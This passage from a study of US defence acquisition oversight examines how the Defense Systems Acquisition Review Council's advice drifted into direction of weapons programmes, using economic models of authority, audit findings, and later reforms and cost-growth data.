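Most of the auditors' remaining recommendations were about records. Staats wanted minutes of every Council and service review, a coordinating paper that included minority views, and a single document containing all of OSD's decisions on a weapon. He suggested issuing the signed paper within about ten working days of a meeting. He also wanted fewer offices to comment on programmes before a review, but wanted OSD's staff to keep their independent evaluations and cost estimates.

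Minutes and written dissents would have made drift easier to see and resist. Service and OSD staff described leaving a meeting believing they had an agreement, then learning that someone had "reconsidered". With minutes, they could have compared what the Council recommended with what the Secretary later signed. A manager could also have checked whether an OSD analyst's demand had come from the Council. A written dissent would have shown the Secretary another option and let members disagree without holding up the paper.

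In his letter, Perry agreed with most of the report but refused the minutes because he thought they would "inhibit full and free discussion". OSD had given the same reason for keeping the auditors out of meetings. The concern has some merit, since members may be less frank if they expect Congress to read their words. A short list of decisions and reasons, without the names of speakers, would have avoided most of that risk.

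Perry added that minority views did appear in some coordinating papers, and more often in the Council's recommendations to the Secretary. The Secretary could therefore learn of a disagreement that a manager working from the coordinating paper might never see. Perry considered the reports and presentation material in OSD's files an adequate historical record of the meetings. The presentation material, however, would mainly preserve what the services had told the Council. A manager who wanted to know what the Council had asked for in return would have had to rely on the memorandum and the memories of those present.

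## Why advice turns into direction

The Council's move into programme detail didn't require a plan. Seven mechanisms can turn a board's advice into direction even when everyone involved does a reasonable job. Economists have modelled the first and tested parts of it in a laboratory, but the evidence for most of the others is limited to case histories and the incentives that reviewers and managers face.

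### When the adviser knows more than the official

An official with the right to decide can lose control of the decision to whoever knows most about it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this with a superior who decides and a subordinate who recommends. Here the superior is the decision authority and the subordinate is the advisory board. At first, neither can tell the several options for a programme apart. Some options are so bad that an uninformed official would rather approve none than pick one at random.

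The model has six main variables:

- *E* is the chance that the official learns what each option is worth, and *e* is the chance that the board does. Each side can raise its own chance by working harder, at a rising cost.
- *B* is the value to the official of the official's favourite option, and *b* is the value to the board of the board's favourite.
- *α* is the share of *B* that the official can expect from the board's favourite, and *β* is the share of *b* that the board can expect from the official's. When both are close to 1, the two sides want nearly the same thing.

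An official who learns the values chooses the official's own favourite. One who does not learn them accepts the board's recommendation, because *αB* is better than nothing. If neither side learns anything, nothing goes ahead. The official's expected gain is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of the official's effort. Each side works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

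- for the official, (1 − *αe*)*B* = the marginal cost of raising *E*
- for the board, (1 − *E*)*b* = the marginal cost of raising *e*

The official investigates less when the board is well informed and shares the official's aims, and the board investigates less when the official is likely to know enough to overrule it.

Suppose *B* is 100, *b* is 40 and *α* is 0.5, and the board's effort costs 25*e*². An official with few programmes pays 80*E*² for knowledge. An official with too many programmes pays four times as much, 320*E*², because every hour spent on one is an hour taken from another. Solving the two equations gives these results:

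| | Official with time | Overloaded official |
|---|---|---|
| Official learns the values and chooses | 50% | 10% |
| Board learns the values | 40% | 72% |
| Official accepts the board's choice | 20% | 65% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 30% | 25% |
| Value of the outcome to the official | 60 | 42.4 |
| Value after the cost of the official's effort | 40 | 39.2 |

When something goes ahead, it is the board's choice 29 per cent of the time under the first official and 87 per cent under the second, who is overloaded. The outcomes are worth 29 per cent less to the overloaded official, but that official saves so much effort that they end up almost as well off. In this example, an official therefore has little personal reason to resist the shift. Urgency has a similar effect, because an official with a close deadline has time only for a quick check.

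The same figures apply one level down if the board can count on the official's signature, with the board as the superior and the programme manager as the subordinate. If the board raises its chance of knowing the best design from 10 to 50 per cent, the manager's chance falls from 72 to 40 per cent. The manager has less reason to spend months studying wings if the board will probably choose the wing. Aghion and Tirole make an exception for misconduct that both sides can recognise in advance, such as embezzlement. Closer checking improves behaviour in those cases, so a board can look for falsified test results without discouraging honest work.

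*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested a version of the model in a laboratory. Participants acting as superiors could keep the right to choose a project or hand it to a subordinate, and both sides could pay for a better chance of learning what the projects were worth. Superiors handed over the right in only about 40 per cent of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected earnings. Between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates, depending on the version of the game, paid nothing to improve their chance of learning the projects' worth, although a small improvement cost almost nothing.

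Behaviour mostly changed in the directions the model predicted. Participants without authority gave up more readily than predicted, which strengthens the argument about managers. The argument about officials is slightly weaker, because participants with authority worked harder than predicted. The game did not test overload, since it paired each superior with only one subordinate.

If officials follow their boards because they are overloaded, officials should reject advice less often in busy years than in quiet ones. A count of rejected recommendations could test this, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates often do not propose what they expect a superior to refuse, so the count may miss some disagreements.

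### Questions that create work

A board can direct work just by asking questions. Suppose a reviewer asks whether an aircraft's landing gear would survive an icy runway, and no existing test covers this. The manager has to design a test, pay for it and find an aircraft while the programme waits for approval. After a few reviews like this, managers start running the tests they expect reviewers to want, so the board influences which tests are run without requesting them.

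Managers often comply with reviewers because arguing would cost more. If a programme's team costs $2 million a week, and a dispute about whether a test is necessary would hold up the gate for four weeks, the dispute would cost $8 million. A manager who thinks the test is useless will still run it if it costs less than that and causes no delay of its own, so the reviewer's question about the test has the effect of an order.

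In *Implementation*, a draft chapter for a handbook on systems analysis, Quade (1980) similarly says that analysts' questions and conversations make them part of the decision-making system from the start of a study, long before they recommend anything.

Fear of interference can also make managers less open. In an extension of Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has early information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. Sharing it benefits the subordinate only if *β* is greater than *e*. If *β* is 0.5, a manager with a 40 per cent chance of knowing the best design gains by sharing, while one with a 72 per cent chance loses. The managers who know most may therefore have the most reason to withhold information, and a board that suspects this will ask more questions.

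Reviewers' questions can direct a programme only if it cannot pass the gate until they are answered, and reviewers use this power more freely when answering takes none of their own time or money. If managers often replied with data they already had, or declined to reply, and still passed the gate on time, the questions probably were not directing the programme.

### Conditions that outlive their gate

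A conditional approval suits a divided board because the programme can proceed and the doubters get some of what they want. It also suits the manager, who would usually rather accept ten instructions than lose a year. Each condition may be sensible, but they accumulate because usually nobody has the job of removing those that earlier boards imposed. A condition can also limit the manager's choices after it has been met. For example, a manager who has built a titanium wing because a board required it can't easily switch to another material.

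Suppose the board adds five conditions at each review, and each condition rules out a fifth of the designs still open to the manager. About 33 per cent of the original designs remain after the first review, 11 per cent after the second and 1 per cent after the fourth. By then the board has almost chosen the design, although each review removed only about two-thirds of the remaining options.

Success can attract further conditions. Quade cites the policy scholar Eugene Bardach, who called this "piling on". A programme that does well early on gains political support, and groups that care little about its purpose then attach their own demands to it. These demands may bury the original goal or drive away the programme's first supporters. Bardach had social policy in mind, but a weapon that has just passed a gate attracts demands for the same reason. It will probably be funded, so an office that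 wants a new radio has good reason to insist that the weapon carry one.

Conditions accumulate less if they expire, or if they specify a result and leave the method to the manager. A list of the conditions in force at each gate would show whether they were accumulating. If later boards regularly cancelled earlier conditions and the list stayed short, something else would have to explain the board's influence.

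### Blame for failure and blame for delay

When a programme fails after passing a gate, investigators can find out who approved it. The harm from a needless delay is harder to see, and people rarely trace it to a particular reviewer. A reviewer worried about blame will therefore want more testing than the programme needs.

Suppose a design may have a fault that would cost the programme 300, and a further test would certainly find it but cost 30 in delay. The test is worth running if the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. But suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss from a failure, through a damaged reputation, and only a hundredth of the loss from delay. The reviewer then weighs a possible loss of 30 against a certain loss of 0.3, and will want the test whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent.

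Managers feel similar pressure from above. Quade observes that senior people tend to notice departures from a plan more than its overall success, so managers look for options with no risk, or at least none their superiors care about. A manager may therefore welcome a board's detailed instructions, because he or she can point to them if something goes wrong.

For a reviewer who fears blame, the safest choice is often to let a programme continue with more instructions attached. Cancelling it makes enemies immediately and removes any chance of proving that it would have failed. Requiring an extra test or a backup system upsets far fewer people. This motive would fit the Council's reluctance to stop the Condor missile at a time when OSD was directing the Army's gun tests.

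The imbalance in blame should be smaller when delay has obvious victims. In *Day After an AIDS Vaccine is Discovered*, Levin expected drug and insurance companies to fear criticism both for holding back a vaccine and for any side effects. Levin still predicted delays, partly because of timidity in professions and institutions, so public pressure may not be enough to correct the bias. Comparing boards would be more informative. If reviewers who were held responsible for delays demanded as many extra tests as those who were not, blame would be a poor explanation for the extra testing.

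### Staff with more than one power

Senior board members usually have other jobs and meet on a given programme only occasionally. Between meetings, permanent staff read the reports, prepare questions and draft the decision for the official to sign. Ten analysts who each send a manager one question a fortnight will send 260 a year, perhaps without the board meeting once.

Staff can also shape a decision before senior officials see it. *Organization and R and D Decision Making* describes how headquarters staff in the US military took part in research decisions and often received complete recommendations from other agencies, the commands that would use a weapon, and its contractors. People who prepare a complete recommendation have usually discarded some of the alternatives.

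The staff's influence grows when their office has other powers over the same programme. Suppose an analyst suggests a different radar, and the analyst's office also reviews next year's budget. The manager can refuse the suggestion, but might then lose funding for something unrelated. The analyst doesn't have to make a threat or even intend one. The Council's research director had this kind of power over several Army programmes.

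Comparing two boards, only one of which has a say over budgets, could show how much that power leads managers to follow the suggestions of a board's staff. If managers gave way to the staff of both boards equally often, the staff's expertise or persistence would be the better explanation. If managers regularly turned down suggestions and kept their funding, that would also count against the budget explanation.

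### Weak management and closer supervision

A board has good reason to look more closely at a poorly managed programme. The 1978 audit of nine defence programmes explained OSD's detailed instructions to the Army this way. Aghion and Tirole's equations show that closer supervision may then weaken the manager further.

When the superior has time, it has a 50 per cent chance of knowing the best option, and the subordinate has a 40 per cent chance. Now suppose the subordinate is replaced by a less able manager, who finds learning twice as hard. If the superior investigated only as much as before, the manager's chance would be 20 per cent. Instead the superior investigates more, which raises its own chance to 57 per cent but discourages the manager, whose chance falls to 17 per cent.

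In this example, the manager's own weakness causes most of the damage, and supervision makes it only a little worse. The model does not include the possibility that capable managers leave because they have so little to decide, which could make the spiral much stronger in a real organisation.

Even when a manager is good, a board may also supervise closely because it cannot measure results. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler on General Electric in the 1980s. Its head office ran the older businesses through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines, medical equipment and other advanced products whose performance was harder to measure. The performance of new weapons is similarly hard to measure.

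Knowing when boards began giving detailed instructions, and to which programmes, helps to separate these explanations. If the instructions began before a programme had any trouble, poor performance cannot have prompted them. If well-run programmes received them as often as badly run ones, managers could not expect to earn more freedom by improving.

### Seventy consents

A programme can stall even when nearly everyone supports it, if enough people have to agree. *The EDA in Oakland* describes how the US Economic Development Administration tried to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. It would pay for an aircraft hangar and terminal and lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available and there seemed to be little conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, who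 studied the case, blamed everyday difficulties such as the number of approvals the project needed.

They considered a hypothetical project that needs 70 independent clearances, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. The chance of getting all 70 is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 per cent. With only 14 clearances, it is just below half. If each clearance has a 99 per cent chance, the chance of getting all 70 is still only 49 per cent.

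Real clearances usually depend on one another, and a project can usually try again after a refusal. If the 70 clearances come in seven groups of ten, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the chance of success rises from 3 to 70 per cent. If they are independent but the project can try once more after each refusal, with the same odds, the chance rises to 84 per cent. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) notes that Bowen had already relaxed the assumption of independence. He also found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. The 3 per cent figure is therefore better treated as a warning about long chains of approval than as a forecast.

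The objections also help to explain how approval becomes direction. If a project needs 70 clearances and each has a 95 per cent chance of being granted, its manager can expect three or four initial refusals. The manager can probably overcome most of them, but often only by making a concession to the person who refused, such as a different supplier, another test or a change to the design. The project survives, but several people who were only supposed to consent to it have now helped to design it. Each Council member had this kind of bargaining power because a coordinating paper needed every member's signature.

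Aghion and Tirole point out that having several superiors can increase a manager's freedom if the superiors must all agree before they intervene. If four officials must all agree to change a manager's plan, any one of them can protect it, but if they must all agree before the programme can proceed, any one of them can stop it. These vetoes would not explain much about why advice turns into direction if adding signatures neither slowed programmes nor changed their plans.

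### The board that approves everything

A board can also fail in the opposite way, by recommending approval for whatever comes before it. This may happen because its agenda is too long, its members don't want to disagree with colleagues, or they get involved too late. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

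Many safeguards against a board directing a programme make this failure more likely, because they limit what the board can find out. In the earlier example, a sponsor pays 100 to design and test a system worth 1,500 before committing 900 to build it, with even odds that the design works. Suppose a board with its own analysts catches 90 per cent of the designs that would fail, and a board without them catches half. The sponsor can expect to gain 155 with the analysts and lose 25 without them. Removing the analysts to stop them meddling therefore makes sense only if their meddling costs the sponsor more than 180.

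Strengthening a board has the opposite risk. Engineers who know enough to find a fault in a wing usually have ideas about how to fix it, and the manager may find them hard to refuse.

Too much direction can lead a board to approve programmes automatically. Once its members have told a manager how to build a wing, they will find it awkward to fail the programme because of that wing. They would be rejecting their own instructions, and the manager could reasonably say so.

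Aghion and Tirole describe one case in which a superior can avoid part of this trade-off. The superior knows one option would be a disaster but cannot tell which, while the subordinate can prove which options are safe. The superior can withhold approval until the subordinate rules out the disaster, and then accept whatever the subordinate prefers. A board could likewise leave an engine's design to the manager but demand proof that the engine will not shed its turbine blades. This works only if the board knows which disaster to ask about and can check the proof.

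### When a board should direct the work

Sometimes a board should choose the method. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this when the superior already knows a great deal from past experience, because the subordinate's own research then matters less. If the subordinate's favourite option is worth half as much to the superior as the best one, a superior who already has at least a 50 per cent chance of knowing the best option should keep the decision, however much harder the subordinate would work with more freedom. A board that has watched the same kind of valve fail in six earlier programmes may be in this position, at least for decisions about the valve.

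Whether mistakes can be undone matters just as much. When they can, the superior can let the manager start work, then step in only if letting the work continue would do more harm than reversing it. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The manager keeps most of the initiative, and the superior can still prevent the worst outcomes. Contingent delegation doesn't help when the first sign of a mistake is the loss of a spacecraft and its crew.

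Suppose a manager's plan has a 5 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000. The board knows a method that would cut the chance to 1 per cent but add delay and extra work equivalent to a loss of 20. Ordering the manager to use it is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by 40. If the damage could be repaired for 100, the order would save only 4 and would not be worth giving. It would also not be worth giving if the board had overrated its method and the chance of permanent loss fell only to 4 per cent, because the saving would then be only 10.

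The case for letting a board direct a programme therefore depends on what the board knows about the particular choice, and seniority or general experience is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Of the two Bushmaster gun tests that OSD ordered, only one proved worthwhile. A board that oversees many programmes may also impose the same mistake on all of them if it is wrong about a method.

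## Reforms of the council and their results, 1981 to 2009

The Council's paperwork kept growing after the delegation of 1977. Packard had given a service 20 pages to make its case, but by 1980 a service had to supply a ten-page decision paper and a programme summary of up to 60 pages. Acker (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council (DSARC)*, also reports that the guidance on what to cover at each milestone had grown from fewer than ten items to ten pages. Each new topic gave some office in OSD another reason to ask for detail. Over the next fifteen years the department tried fewer milestones, a shorter chain of command, a new board and earlier contact with reviewers.

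### Fewer milestones, 1981

Frank Carlucci became deputy secretary in 1981 under Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who blamed cost overruns partly on OSD's detailed control of programmes. Weinberger's remedy was "controlled decentralization", in which OSD would make policy and the services would carry it out. Carlucci gave five working groups a month to recommend improvements, because he thought the department had enough studies already. The 32 measures that resulted, which Fox describes, became known as the Carlucci initiatives.

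Several of these reforms changed the Council directly. OSD would make two milestone decisions on a programme instead of four. The decision on whether the department needed a weapon moved into the yearly budget review, and a service could approve production itself if the programme had stayed within its thresholds. The service secretaries gained permanent seats on the Council. Carlucci also raised the cost levels at which a programme came before the Council. The level for production doubled to $1 billion, and the level for development rose from $100 million to $200 million according to Fox, or to $300 million according to Acker. About ten programmes, a fifth of those due for review that year, immediately dropped off the Council's list.

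The most serious omission in Packard's rules was that they set no limit on what reviewers could ask for. A directive of March 1982 allowed reviewers to request only the data that senior officials needed for their own decisions. The principle was right, but almost any test result has some bearing on whether a weapon is ready, so a determined analyst could still justify most requests.

Carlucci found it hard to decentralise without giving orders. His notes for a meeting in October 1981 show that he planned to tell the services that if they did not find programmes to cancel, he would. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research who chaired the Council, announced that no weapon would pass a review unless the budget had enough money for it. The test was sensible because the Council had often approved weapons the department could not afford, but it gave reviewers one more subject to examine.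 The Navy insisted on keeping its own reviews at all four old milestones.

The initiatives soon lost momentum. A new instruction in March 1983 limited the length of the main documents but required more annexes, which did not count towards the limit. Carlucci left the department that year, and OSD issued its last progress report in June 1984. GAO found in 1986 that OSD had fully carried out only 8 of the 32 measures, a finding OSD called "highly subjective". More than half of the 54 programme managers in GAO's sample thought the initiatives had made little or no difference.

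Congress meanwhile set its own thresholds in law. The Nunn-McCurdy amendment of 1982 required the department to notify Congress when a programme's costs grew by more than 15 per cent. If they grew by more than 25 per cent, the programme would end unless the Secretary certified that it was essential and that its management could control costs. Fox reports that the amendment rarely led to a cancellation but often led to changes, such as redesigning a weather satellite with less capability. The Council had also preferred changing programmes to stopping them.

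### The evaluation of 1983

Acker's evaluation appeared too soon to judge Carlucci's changes, but it covers the Council's first 14 years in detail. The Defense Systems Management College, the department's school for programme managers, commissioned it. The evaluators counted 319 reviews of about 160 programmes from 1969 to the end of 1982. The table groups their yearly figures.

| Years | Reviews per year | Share held outside the milestones |
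|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | 24 | 27% |
| 1974–1976 | 36 | 36% |
| 1977–1979 | 17 | 14% |
| 1980–1982 | 13 | 46% |

These figures are not comparable with those in GAO's 1978 audit, which found 178 reviews to the end of 1976, while Acker counted 230. The two teams presumably counted different meetings. In Acker's series, the Council's workload had already fallen by more than half before Carlucci arrived, so his initiatives cannot explain most of the decline. Reviews outside the milestones made up nearly half of the total in the last three years, although with only 13 reviews a year, a few extra meetings would change that share considerably.

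The evaluators then studied 16 programmes closely. Most had been through at least two reviews and had costs or schedules that had changed either very little or a great deal. The evaluators then adjusted the list to balance the services and types of weapon. The 16 cases show in detail how reviews affected managers but, because of how they were selected, cannot show how common any problem was.

Acker judged the process effective because programmes did not move to a new phase without the Secretary's authorisation, managers got the decisions they needed, and preparing for a review imposed some discipline. These are modest standards, because a board could meet all of them while making poor decisions.

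He also judged it inefficient, mainly because of the preparation. The office running NAVSTAR, the satellite navigation system now called GPS, estimated that it held about 70 meetings and briefings before its review in June 1979. The office for a ground-launched cruise missile spent the equivalent of about seven people's full-time work for three months on preparation. Most of the briefings took place inside the services, where each level of command wanted to hear the case before passing it up. OSD was therefore responsible for only part of the burden, although the services rehearsed so much because they did not know what OSD would ask.

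The Secretary or deputy secretary was slow to sign decisions after reviews, taking 45 days on average, with a range of 3 to 162. The longest wait was for a Navy helicopter system, whose managers went ahead on verbal approval.

Yet Acker could not show that all this preparation raised costs or lengthened programmes, though the evaluation does not rule out either effect. All 16 programmes had been through the Council, so the evaluators had no unreviewed programmes to compare them with. Many files had disappeared, and most of the people involved had moved on. Preparation also coincided with the busiest period of a programme, when the office was finishing tests and negotiating contracts, so its effect is hard to isolate.

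### Direction in the 16 programmes

The case histories are better evidence of drift than the counts. Harpoon, a Navy anti-ship missile, went through three reviews in the year to June 1975, two of them unplanned. After the third, OSD offices asked for information they had never required before, and an internal Navy memo called the requests "micromanagement at its worst". TACTAS, a Navy towed sonar, had broken its cost and schedule thresholds by May 1977 and eventually fell four years behind, but the Council did not review it again. Thresholds should have determined which programmes came back to the Council early, but in these two cases they did not.

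Copperhead, a laser-guided artillery shell, shows how a performance threshold can turn into an instruction about how to achieve that performance. The Army had met the threshold for the chance of destroying a target with a single shot, but reliability, one of several factors in that figure, was still too low. The department approved production in December 1979 but capped it at 200 shells a month until reliability reached 80 per cent. OSD may have had good reasons to worry about unreliable shells, but the Army could no longer make up for weakness in one factor with strength in another.

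A decision could add a new weapon to the one under review. In January 1977 the Council reviewed an air-launched cruise missile for the Air Force. The decision memorandum eight days later also ordered the Air Force to develop a ground-launched version, for which it had no approved requirement and no plan of use. The Air Force took almost two years to define the programme. The deputy secretary had the legal power to give this order, so it was not drift in the strict sense. But several officials complained to the evaluators that decision memoranda contained items the Council had never discussed, which suggests that the people drafting them could add their own instructions.

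Conditions did not always accumulate. The Bradley infantry vehicle won approval for production in February 1980 with eleven conditions, and the Army and OSD staff had settled all but one of them by the time the Council met again in October. The Army gave 22 briefings to prepare for that meeting.

Senior officials were often absent. At least three of the four original members, or their successors in the same posts, were present together at only 55 per cent of the reviews in Acker's sample. In a wider group of reviews from 1979 to 1982, three of the four were present less than a quarter of the time, and all four were never present together. Deputies and analysts took their places. Before one review of Roland, an air-defence missile, the Army prepared for a much larger review than the chair wanted, apparently because staff had worked without guidance. They had sent the Army a long list of topics,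 including the missile's armour, survivability and place in the wider air-defence system. Less than two months later the research director named only three concerns: recent test results, the schedule and the money.

Acker recommended keeping the Council but putting one official in charge of what OSD's staff asked for before a review. He also wanted senior officials to receive routine reports between milestones, so that their staff would not have to relearn each programme at each one. He recognised that this monitoring could itself become detailed management.

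### A shorter chain of command, 1986

President Reagan brought Packard back in 1985 to lead a commission on defence management, after scandals over contractor fraud and overpriced spare parts. Members of Congress introduced more than 140 bills on defence buying that year. The Packard Commission reported in 1986 that nobody senior in OSD supervised the buying of weapons full time. Responsibility had become scattered among OSD's offices and the services, and nobody could be held to account for the results.

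Packard's commission proposed that each programme manager report to a programme executive officer in charge of a group of programmes. That officer would report to the service's civilian acquisition executive, who would answer to a new under secretary of defense for acquisition. The manager would also agree to a baseline, a set of fixed targets for the programme's cost, performance and schedule. Dillard (2005), in *Controlling Risk in Defense Acquisition Programs*, quotes the commission's view that the executives should let a manager run the programme as long as it kept to the baseline.

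The baseline revived Packard's thresholds of 1969. The chain was the more original part of the plan, because it identified who was entitled to give a manager orders. Under the chain, an OSD specialist who wanted a different radar could not order the manager to change it, but could still delay the programme's next review.

Reagan and Congress adopted most of the plan in 1986. The Senate wanted the under secretary to "supervise" the services' purchases, the House of Representatives preferred "direct", and the House's wording became law. Richard Godwin, an executive from the engineering company Bechtel, took the job, but the wording did little to help him. When he reversed the Navy secretary's decision to cancel a laser-guided shell called Deadeye, the Navy secretary appealed to William Taft, the deputy secretary. Taft ruled in February 1987 that the under secretary could not overrule a service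 secretary in disputes over how to carry out a programme. Godwin also wanted the services' acquisition executives to report directly to him, but Taft decided that they would report through their service secretaries.

Godwin resigned in September 1987, saying he had been unable to carry out the commission's recommendations. He had formal authority that he could not use, whereas OSD's staff in the 1970s had often got their way without any. James Woolsey, a commission member who had expected the post to deal mainly with policy and procedures, thought Congress had misunderstood it.

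The chain survived, and managers still reported through programme executive officers decades later, but at first the services mostly added it to what they already had. GAO officials told Congress in 1988 that the Air Force's acquisition staff worked much as before under a new superior, while the Army's chief of staff had become noticeably less involved. Other GAO officials reported in 1989 that all three services had laid the new structure over the old one. Dillard cites a study from the same period in which military research fellows found that OSD's staff still had too much power relative to managers. The fellows recommended that OSD hold only one of a programme's five reviews, the one before full development, and leave the other four to the services.

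### A board whose chair makes the decision

The Defense Acquisition Board (the Board) replaced the Council in 1987. It advised the new under secretary, who also chaired it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, was its deputy chair, and the service secretaries were members.

Joining the two roles made responsibility clearer, because the official who heard the evidence now also made the decision. But it also removed an outside check. A Secretary could reject the Council's advice, whereas an under secretary who has led the discussion and shaped the recommendation is unlikely to reject it.

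If a decision authority never departs from the board's advice, that is weak evidence of drift when the authority also chairs the board, as the under secretary did after 1987. For those years, it is more useful to compare the under secretary's decisions with what the staff recommended beforehand. If the two almost always matched on disputed points, the staff may have been deciding.

Advisers also had closer contact with managers than the decision authority did. Dillard reports that a manager and the decision authority rarely communicated directly, because two levels of officials stood between them, and that OSD's staff were in touch with the manager more often.

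### Reviewers who join the team, 1995

Much of that contact came through integrated product teams, which the department adopted in 1995. Staff from OSD and the services worked alongside the programme's own people so that they could raise objections while plans were still in draft. A senior "overarching" team dealt with major programmes before they reached the Board.

Acker's case histories show why involving OSD offices from the start was attractive. Eleven days before NAVSTAR's review in 1979, OSD's list of unresolved issues was still growing. In 1977 the director of the F-16 fighter programme had spent about six months preparing for a production review when, in the last few days, OSD offices sent new questions about staffing estimates, false radar alarms and engine stalls. If those offices had joined the work at the start, they could have asked the same questions when they were easier to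 answer.

Early contact may lead reviewers to direct a programme less or more, depending on how many more requests it produces. Suppose a design change costs $10 million one month before a review but $1 million two years earlier. Early contact saves money if reviewers make the same requests sooner. If regular meetings lead them to make more than ten times as many, the changes cost more than before, and the programme manager has less say over the design.

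The teams also made influence harder to trace. When the Council ordered a retest, the order usually appeared in a signed memorandum. But a team member from OSD could suggest a retest at a working meeting, and if the manager wrote it into the plan, the plan would look like the manager's own. The manager might have agreed with the suggestion or given in to someone whose office would later comment on the programme. Reviewers who had helped write a plan would also find it harder to reject.

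Dillard reports that the standard timetable for preparing an OSD review was still six months in 2003, as it had been for many years. If the teams had settled most issues early, the department should have been able to shorten that period. The teams therefore seem to have added continuous contact with reviewers without replacing much of the formal preparation. Reviewers now had more opportunities to direct programmes, and no new rule set out when managers could refuse. But Dillard did not count the requests from OSD's staff, and the unchanged timetable does not prove that they used the contact to direct programmes.

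### Fourteen reviews in eleven years

In October 2002 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary, cancelled the department's acquisition rules to encourage flexibility and innovation. The temporary guidance that replaced them called for decentralising responsibility as far as practical and keeping reporting to a minimum. Dillard, a former manager of Army missile programmes, compared the permanent rules of May 2003 with earlier versions and found that they moved towards more centralised responsibility and more reporting.

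| Framework | Phases | Decision reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5 | 5 |
| 1996 | 4 | 4 |
| 2003 | 5 | Up to 6 |

The number of reviews fell in 1996 before it rose, so central control did not grow steadily over the whole period. But the 2003 rules also moved decisions upwards. Under the 1996 rules, a service secretary had often approved the first small batch of production, whereas in 2003 all six reviews took place at OSD level. One of them, the design readiness review, had developed from a technical review that managers had run themselves. The department turned this operational work into a gate openly, through its rules, and not by drift.

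The department's preferred way of developing weapons added more reviews. Managers were to deliver a weapon in stages, starting with a version that had perhaps 80 per cent of the intended capability. Each later stage needed its own decisions to begin development and production. In an example from official guidance, a two-stage system would go through at least 14 reviews in its first eleven years. If each took the standard six months to prepare and none overlapped, the manager would spend 84 of those 132 months preparing for reviews. The real figure would be lower, since some reviews need less work and some preparation can serve two reviews.

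Dillard argued that a large organisation facing rapid technical change should leave more decisions to the people closest to the work. His evidence on the burden of reviews consisted of anecdotes, including an interview with one unnamed official, and no major programme had yet gone through the whole 2003 framework. More gates can also be worthwhile if they stop bad designs early, and GAO was calling for stronger controls at the same time. Dillard does show that the department increased central review while telling managers it was doing the opposite. A 2015 audit measured the burden of reviews more directly.

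### Cost growth before and after 1969

McNicol tested whether any of these changes affected what weapons cost. He used unit cost, which is the total spent on development and production divided by the number of finished weapons. He compared the unit cost estimated at the decision to begin full development with the actual unit cost when purchases ended, adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number bought.

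The adjustment for quantity matters because buying fewer units raises the unit cost even when a programme is well managed. Suppose the department plans to spend $1 billion developing an aircraft and $40 million building each of 100, for a unit cost of $50 million. It then buys only 50. Production costs rise to $44 million each, because workers have less chance to learn, and the unit cost rises 28 per cent to $64 million. McNicol used the relation between quantity and production cost to estimate what the original 100 would have cost. In this example, that adjustment removes the increase.

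He then compared programmes that began under different policies between the financial years 1965 and 2009. His analysis allowed for how long each programme lasted, how strongly programmes were competing for money when its development began, and whether budgets later became more generous. Services have more reason to submit an optimistic estimate when money is tight, and a programme that started with too little money can get the full amount it needs if budgets rise.

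Unit costs grew by an average of about 74 per cent in the years before Packard's reforms of 1969 and about 37 per cent afterwards. These averages are not adjusted for how long programmes lasted, but the fall remained statistically significant when McNicol allowed for duration and funding. Changes in policy from 1980 to 2009 brought no further significant reduction.

Most of the improvement came from a fall in the number of programmes with extremely high growth. In a hypothetical group of ten programmes, if eight grow by 30 per cent and two by 250 per cent, the average is 74 per cent. If those two grow by only 65 per cent, the average halves to 37 per cent, even though the other eight have not changed. The 1969 reforms may therefore have prevented extreme growth in a few programmes without much reducing growth in ordinary ones.

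### How much the gates can claim

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the 1969 reforms worked. Dews and colleagues found in 1979 that they had reduced growth in unit cost, but Asher and Maggelet concluded a year later that they had not. Tyson and colleagues found in 1992 that particular features of the reforms had helped. In 1993 Drezner and colleagues argued that the apparent benefit disappeared once they took account of how long programmes lasted. McNicol's result is stronger than the earlier favourable ones because he allowed for duration as well as funding, but he was still comparing periods in which several things changed at once.

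The most important of these was the type of contract. When Packard added gates, he also ended total package procurement and discouraged fixed-price contracts for development. McNicol thinks the change in contracts alone explains a substantial part of the fall in cost growth. He also suspects that unsuccessful experiments with contract types caused very high cost growth in five programmes that began development in the late 1990s. His statistics leave out four of the five because they were unfinished at the end of the 2016 financial year.

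McNicol nevertheless attributes some of the improvement to the gates. Packard required more work on risky technology before full development, and his review process was better specified than McNamara's and probably more acceptable to the services. Both changes should have made the estimates at the development decision more realistic. The combination of gates and early testing plausibly helped, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from it.

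The lack of further progress after 1980 does not prove that the later reforms were useless. McNicol found that Packard's basic arrangements stayed in place throughout, and that many later changes were trivial, brief or aimed at something other than cost. The reforms of the 1990s, for example, were largely about access to commercial technology. A reform that left the gates largely unchanged had little chance of changing the results. Small effects could also have gone unnoticed because programme costs vary so widely.

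McNicol's breakdown of cost growth suggests why closer supervision between gates might achieve little. He examined 45 programmes that entered development when budgets were tight, between 1987 and 2002, and whose unit costs also grew by 37 per cent on average. He estimated the sources as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unrealistic estimates at the development decision | 21 |
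| Later decisions to change the weapon's capability | 12 |
| Management failures and outside events | 4 |

These are rough estimates based on OSD's own classification of causes, and management failures might have cost more without supervision. But if the figures are approximately right, the largest savings were available at the gate, where the decision authority could refuse an unrealistic estimate. An analyst who telephoned managers every week would mostly be addressing the smallest of the three sources.

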